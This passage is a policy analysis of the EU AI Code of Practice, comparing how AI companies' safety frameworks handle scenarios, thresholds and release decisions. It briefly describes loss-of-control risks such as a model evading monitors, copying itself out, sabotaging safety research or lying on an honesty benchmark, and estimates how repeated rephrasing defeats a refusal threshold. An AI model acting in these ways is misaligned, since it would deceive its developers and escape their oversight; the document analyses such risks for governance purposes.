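Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office, and the public can't read them. Outsiders can see who signed the Code, the safety frameworks that companies have published, and the "system cards" in which companies describe a new model's tests and risks. System cards are separate from Model Reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, commits the company to documenting its risk assessments in a Model Report and also to publishing details in system cards or other reporting. Public documents are therefore only a proxy for Model Reports, because a company that publishes little detail may have given the AI Office a thorough account.

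### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories by February 2026. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, plus xAI, which signed one. An earlier copy of that list had 28 companies besides xAI. Eight of them, including Lawise and Humane Technology, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has joined. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear on both lists.

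The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many Model Reports the AI Office receives, because only providers of models with systemic risk have to submit one, and the Commission's list doesn't mark which signatories those are.

Anthropic and OpenAI both presented the Code as an extension of what they already did. Anthropic wrote that the Code's frameworks would build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. It also wanted flexibility, because the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the Code covers and different risks needed different methods. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework, system cards and outside testers in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*. It made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the version it had read. Much of the announcement was about data centres, education and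 investment.

Google was less enthusiastic. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it called the final text an improvement on the drafters' starting point but remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign once it had read the documents, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

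None of these statements committed a company to a particular scenario, test or limit on risk. If the Code mostly put existing practice into writing, as Anthropic and OpenAI suggested, then the value of a company's signature depends on how good its practice already was.

### Who refused, and who signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

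It is fair to say that the Model Report goes beyond the Act, because Article 55 doesn't mention one. This is a weaker reason for calling the Code overreach, since the Code is voluntary and binds only those who sign it. Meta must still meet the four duties in Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it supplies, and the AI Office may have to request documents from Meta that a Signatory has promised to send.

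xAI split the difference. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters (2025) reported. In a post on X quoted by CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, xAI supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions overreaching. So xAI has made the same promise about Model Reports as OpenAI and Anthropic, and its published objections do not concern risk assessment.

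Chinese developers are also missing from the list. Their absence matters more for the AI Office than for the Code, because officials have very little information to start with when a company has neither signed nor published a framework.

### What company frameworks contained in 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the Code's Measures with the public safety frameworks of eight AI companies, summarising what each company had written on the same subject. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) covers scenarios and risk modelling, and companion sheets cover thresholds and decisions. The institute found no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

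Because of when the other five frameworks were published, the comparison is a good record of where those companies started but poor evidence of whether any of them later broke a promise. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks dated from the spring of 2025, before the Code was final. Meta published its framework four days after the Code came out, shortly before rejecting the Code. Only Google's and xAI's frameworks dated from after the duties began to apply.

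Only Google's framework touched on all four specified risks, and Google treated both harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as exploratory. Anthropic consulted experts and decided that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and listed long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks as topics for further research. Meta focused on cyber-attacks and on chemical and biological weapons. xAI grouped risks under two broad headings, malicious use and loss of control.

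Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described how they modelled risks, but none of them published a list of scenarios or a complete risk model. Anthropic mapped attackers, the routes they could take and the harms they could cause. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approved its threat models. Google looked for "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm.

The table shows how the five frameworks address one risk, biological and chemical weapons. It uses the institute's summaries of scenarios and the Future of Life Institute's sheets on thresholds and decisions.

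| Company | Scenario | Test tied to it | Threshold | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mapped internally, not published | No clear link to particular tests | Two capability levels, described in words | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then the board and a trust review |
| OpenAI | Mapped internally, not published | No clear link to particular tests | "High" and "Critical", described in words | Leadership decides on an internal group's advice, and a board committee can reverse it |
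| Google | Not listed | "Early warning" tests for an approaching threshold | Capability levels, described in words | Internal councils approve a response plan |
| Meta | One or two for each catastrophic outcome, without the detailed steps | Whether the model has the abilities the scenario needs | Whether the model alone makes the scenario possible | A leadership team decides, guided by the threshold |
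| xAI | Five critical steps, not joined into a scenario | A set of harmless and restricted questions | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No defined procedure |

Meta linked scenarios to thresholds most clearly, although it declined to sign the Code. Under its framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a whole scenario, and would not release one that gave significant help without uniquely enabling it. But Meta had no corresponding measure of whether its safeguards worked. It also withheld the steps of each attack for security reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether its tests covered the hard steps.

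xAI had the opposite problem. Anyone can check a limit of 1 in 20, but the institute found that the company hadn't tied it to a scenario or to any particular safeguard. How much protection it gives depends on the attacker. If a model answers just under 5% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, somebody who rephrases one question 14 times has about an even chance of an answer (1 − 0.95^14 = 51%). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse its close variants, and a company may notice the repetition. A scenario would have forced xAI to decide how persistent an attacker it had in mind.

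xAI's limit for loss of control was even odder, since the model only had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A model that lied on 49 out of 100 questions would pass. xAI also wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. There can be good reasons to overrule a benchmark, but under the Code a Signatory would have to give them in its Model Report.

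Two releases from 2025 show how companies applied these frameworks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed internal and external tests of GPT-5 and concluded that its reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking, had reached the "High" threshold. The model therefore needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk, and outside testers tried to break them before launch. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model did not need a comprehensive assessment because it was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors, and that automated tests ruled out the next level of danger. As the institute summarised them, both accounts go from test results to a threshold and then to safeguards. They resemble the shorter of the two justifications discussed under Measure 7.2, which is easy to follow but does not specify the attack that caused concern.

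### How the frameworks scored against other industries

A second comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), used a much stricter standard. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gave a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

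Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The team also worked out a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best answer any competitor had given to each criterion:

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
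| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **51%** |

A company with weak governance could improve a great deal by copying its competitors. For example, it could appoint an executive risk officer. The median score for this was 0%, and only Anthropic documented anything similar. The company would learn far less from its competitors about how much risk to accept. Risk tolerance connects test results to a release decision, but every company scored below 25% on defining it, and most relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any way of measuring them.

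Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies committed to almost nothing on looking for unknown risks, and described research directions where they should have described safeguards against loss of control. They especially criticized discretionary wording. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing development, a regulator can't later establish whether it kept its word. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. The Code addresses this by requiring a changelog with reasons.

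The team scored companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and looked at whether a commitment was present more than at its quality, so the low scores do not mean that these companies were breaching the Code. The scoring criteria came from an earlier paper led by Campos, who was also one of the scorers, and everyone on the team worked at SaferAI at the time. A group with a different idea of good risk management might have produced different totals, but it would have had more trouble disputing the pattern, because the quotations behind every score are published.

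### An example written from the Code

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted a Framework for an imaginary developer, based on the Code. It published the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) in August 2025 and revised it in November. Anyone may copy it. The November version has a key that shows what comes from the Code, what from California's law on frontier AI, and what METR added as an example or as best practice.

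METR's cyber tier begins when a fully elicited model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer can test this by timing experts on a range of challenges and measuring how often the model solves those of each length. Before it releases such a model, the imaginary company must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking features, monitor for criminal use and filter harmful answers.

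This describes the test much more precisely than most of what companies had published, but it does not explain the choice of eight hours. METR argues that a model at that level would significantly lower the barriers to sophisticated attacks. To show that a model at seven hours was acceptable, a Signatory would still need a scenario in which the extra hour made a difference.

The biological and chemical tier covers expert guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR presumes that a model has reached this tier if it scores about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers all took precautions because they could not rule out this risk. The presumption is practical, but it rests on other companies' caution rather than evidence of harm. METR allows a laboratory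 study to overturn it. A Signatory could cite the trial with 153 novices described earlier, but it would have to explain why the result still holds for a newer model.

METR wrote two tiers for loss of control. The first covers automating AI research and uses the same eight-hour measure, or a doubling of researchers' speed. The second covers sabotage inside the company, which METR defines by outcomes such as a model copying itself outside the company, corrupting safety research or secretly making its successors misaligned. These outcomes are close to being scenarios and give testers something definite to look for, but METR sets no numerical threshold for the sabotage tier.

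METR's later templates leave some decisions to the developer. The August version has a placeholder for the harmful manipulation tier. The November version lists points at which to run lighter tests, such as every doubling of effective computing power, and leaves a space for the company to justify them. An earlier METR template included example wording for "systemic risk scenarios" as a separate component, but neither later version has a heading for scenarios in its table of contents.

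A Signatory that copied METR's November example would risk falling short of the Code's requirement for a state-of-the-art Framework. METR warns that it doesn't consider the example state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Separate documents for the law

When the Code appeared, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would probably make the leading companies' practices safer. The most visible change since then has been in documentation, which California has influenced at least as much as the EU. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. The Code requires only a public summary, and only in some cases.

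Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best, even where that differs from the law. According to the announcement, the compliance document covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. Harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, is not on that list, though Anthropic may have covered it in the Framework it gave to the AI Office.

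Anthropic has also changed its voluntary policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, has a chapter on Risk Reports, with rules on their contents, timing, publication, redaction and external review. These reports are the closest thing in the policy to a public Model Report, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy without asking the AI Office.

xAI (2025) stated in its framework of 30 December 2025 that the document complied with the Californian law. By the end of June 2026 it had a new version, in which xAI (2026) cautioned that it is difficult to "comprehensively anticipate and model" everything the public might do with its models. That is true, but it is no excuse for leaving out the attacks that are reasonably foreseeable.

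Google instead revised its existing framework, releasing version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and noted that Google had merged misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. It found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

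Anthropic argued that the Californian law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. But Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore remove precise promises from the public text. The fine is small for companies of this size, so this incentive may have little effect, but it is a reason not to treat a vague public framework as proof of vague practice.

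### What OpenAI published under the Code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, explicitly serves as both the company's framework under the Californian law and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and may use different definitions.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Preparedness Framework counted harm as severe if it caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document's definition includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in losses. A cyber-attack that cost European hospitals 5 billion dollars would count under the second definition but not the first. The phrase "single incident" doesn't fit slowly accumulating harms such as discrimination well, although OpenAI's wording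 doesn't restrict systemic risk to single incidents.

OpenAI's wording on the link between scenarios and tests is firmer than the Code's. The company commits to using evaluations "to test the specific threats and risk scenarios" that its threat modelling has identified. It doesn't publish any of those scenarios or name any tests, so readers can't judge how well the two match.

The risk tiers are more informative:

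| Risk | Does OpenAI estimate probability and severity? | Published tiers | What the middle tier means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Three | The model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Three, for biological and chemical threats | The model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats |
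| Loss of control | Yes | Three, mostly exploratory | The model matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet | None | – |

For its middle CBRN tier, OpenAI compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, the baseline avoids the slow upward drift that Williams and colleagues feared.

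OpenAI has no published tier for nuclear or radiological weapons. It argues that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject without access to secret information. METR also left both out of its example, reasoning that dirty bombs would kill relatively few people and that AI can't supply nuclear material. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a low risk, but the Code specifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they belong in a Model Report as an argument about probability and severity.

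The tier for loss of control combines skill at complex work with the ability to evade monitoring, and a model could have one without the other. A model might be able to hide from its monitors but be too unreliable to finish a complex project, or it might work as well as any expert but get caught whenever it misbehaves. Neither model clearly belongs in the middle tier as OpenAI describes it, and the two would need very different safeguards. OpenAI says most of these tiers are provisional, and it could solve the problem by scoring skill and evasion separately.

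### The missing tier for manipulation

OpenAI writes that its work on harmful manipulation is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may address many such risks better than testing the model beforehand. This is a reasonable argument for influence operations, where a model's skill at writing political posts may matter less than how many fake accounts a campaign controls. Monitoring also lets the developer see a thousand similar requests from one customer, which laboratory tests cannot show.

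The argument is weaker for manipulation in conversation, because Google's manipulation study, described earlier, shows that a developer can test how a model influences people who talk to it. In any case, the Code doesn't offer this choice, because it requires tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI had not met that requirement in May 2026, unless its confidential Framework contains a tier that the summary leaves out.

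Like OpenAI, other organisations have struggled with manipulation risk. Anthropic had set it aside in 2025, Google's threshold for it was exploratory, and METR left a blank. The Code has led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk, but listing it is of limited use if the company has no level at which it would act.

### Release decisions and updates

OpenAI's account of how it accepts a risk follows the Code closely. The company decides in advance which test scores would indicate a new tier, adds a safety margin, and records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. It treats the result of each round of elicitation as a minimum, because users may later get better performance from the model. If the remaining risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards.

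A model that does badly on a suitable test is probably below the tier, but a high score does not prove that a model has reached it. When a score is high, OpenAI therefore looks at expert red-teaming, outside evaluations and other evidence before making a "holistic judgment", which leaves plenty of room for argument. As an example of its caution, OpenAI notes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so every time.

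Some of OpenAI's public wording is looser than the Code. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code makes external evaluation the default for each systemic risk. OpenAI also says its processes apply to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, while Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale.

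The public text also contains little about special versions of a model. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, promoted Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that is meant to let legitimate defenders use the company's cyber capabilities while limiting misuse. The Frontier Governance Framework has no separate tier or test for such a programme, although GovAI's advice to evaluate trusted access in biology applies equally to hacking.

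OpenAI's wording also differs from the Code's on the six-monthly update. The Code allows an exception only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances are unchanged, whereas OpenAI applies it if the model's *capabilities* have not *materially* changed. If OpenAI connected an otherwise unchanged model to its users' bank accounts, the model's affordances would change, so the Code would still require the update but OpenAI's version would not. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI undertakes to update the report if a new integration materially increases the risk, which would cover the worst cases, but OpenAI would decide whether the increase was material.
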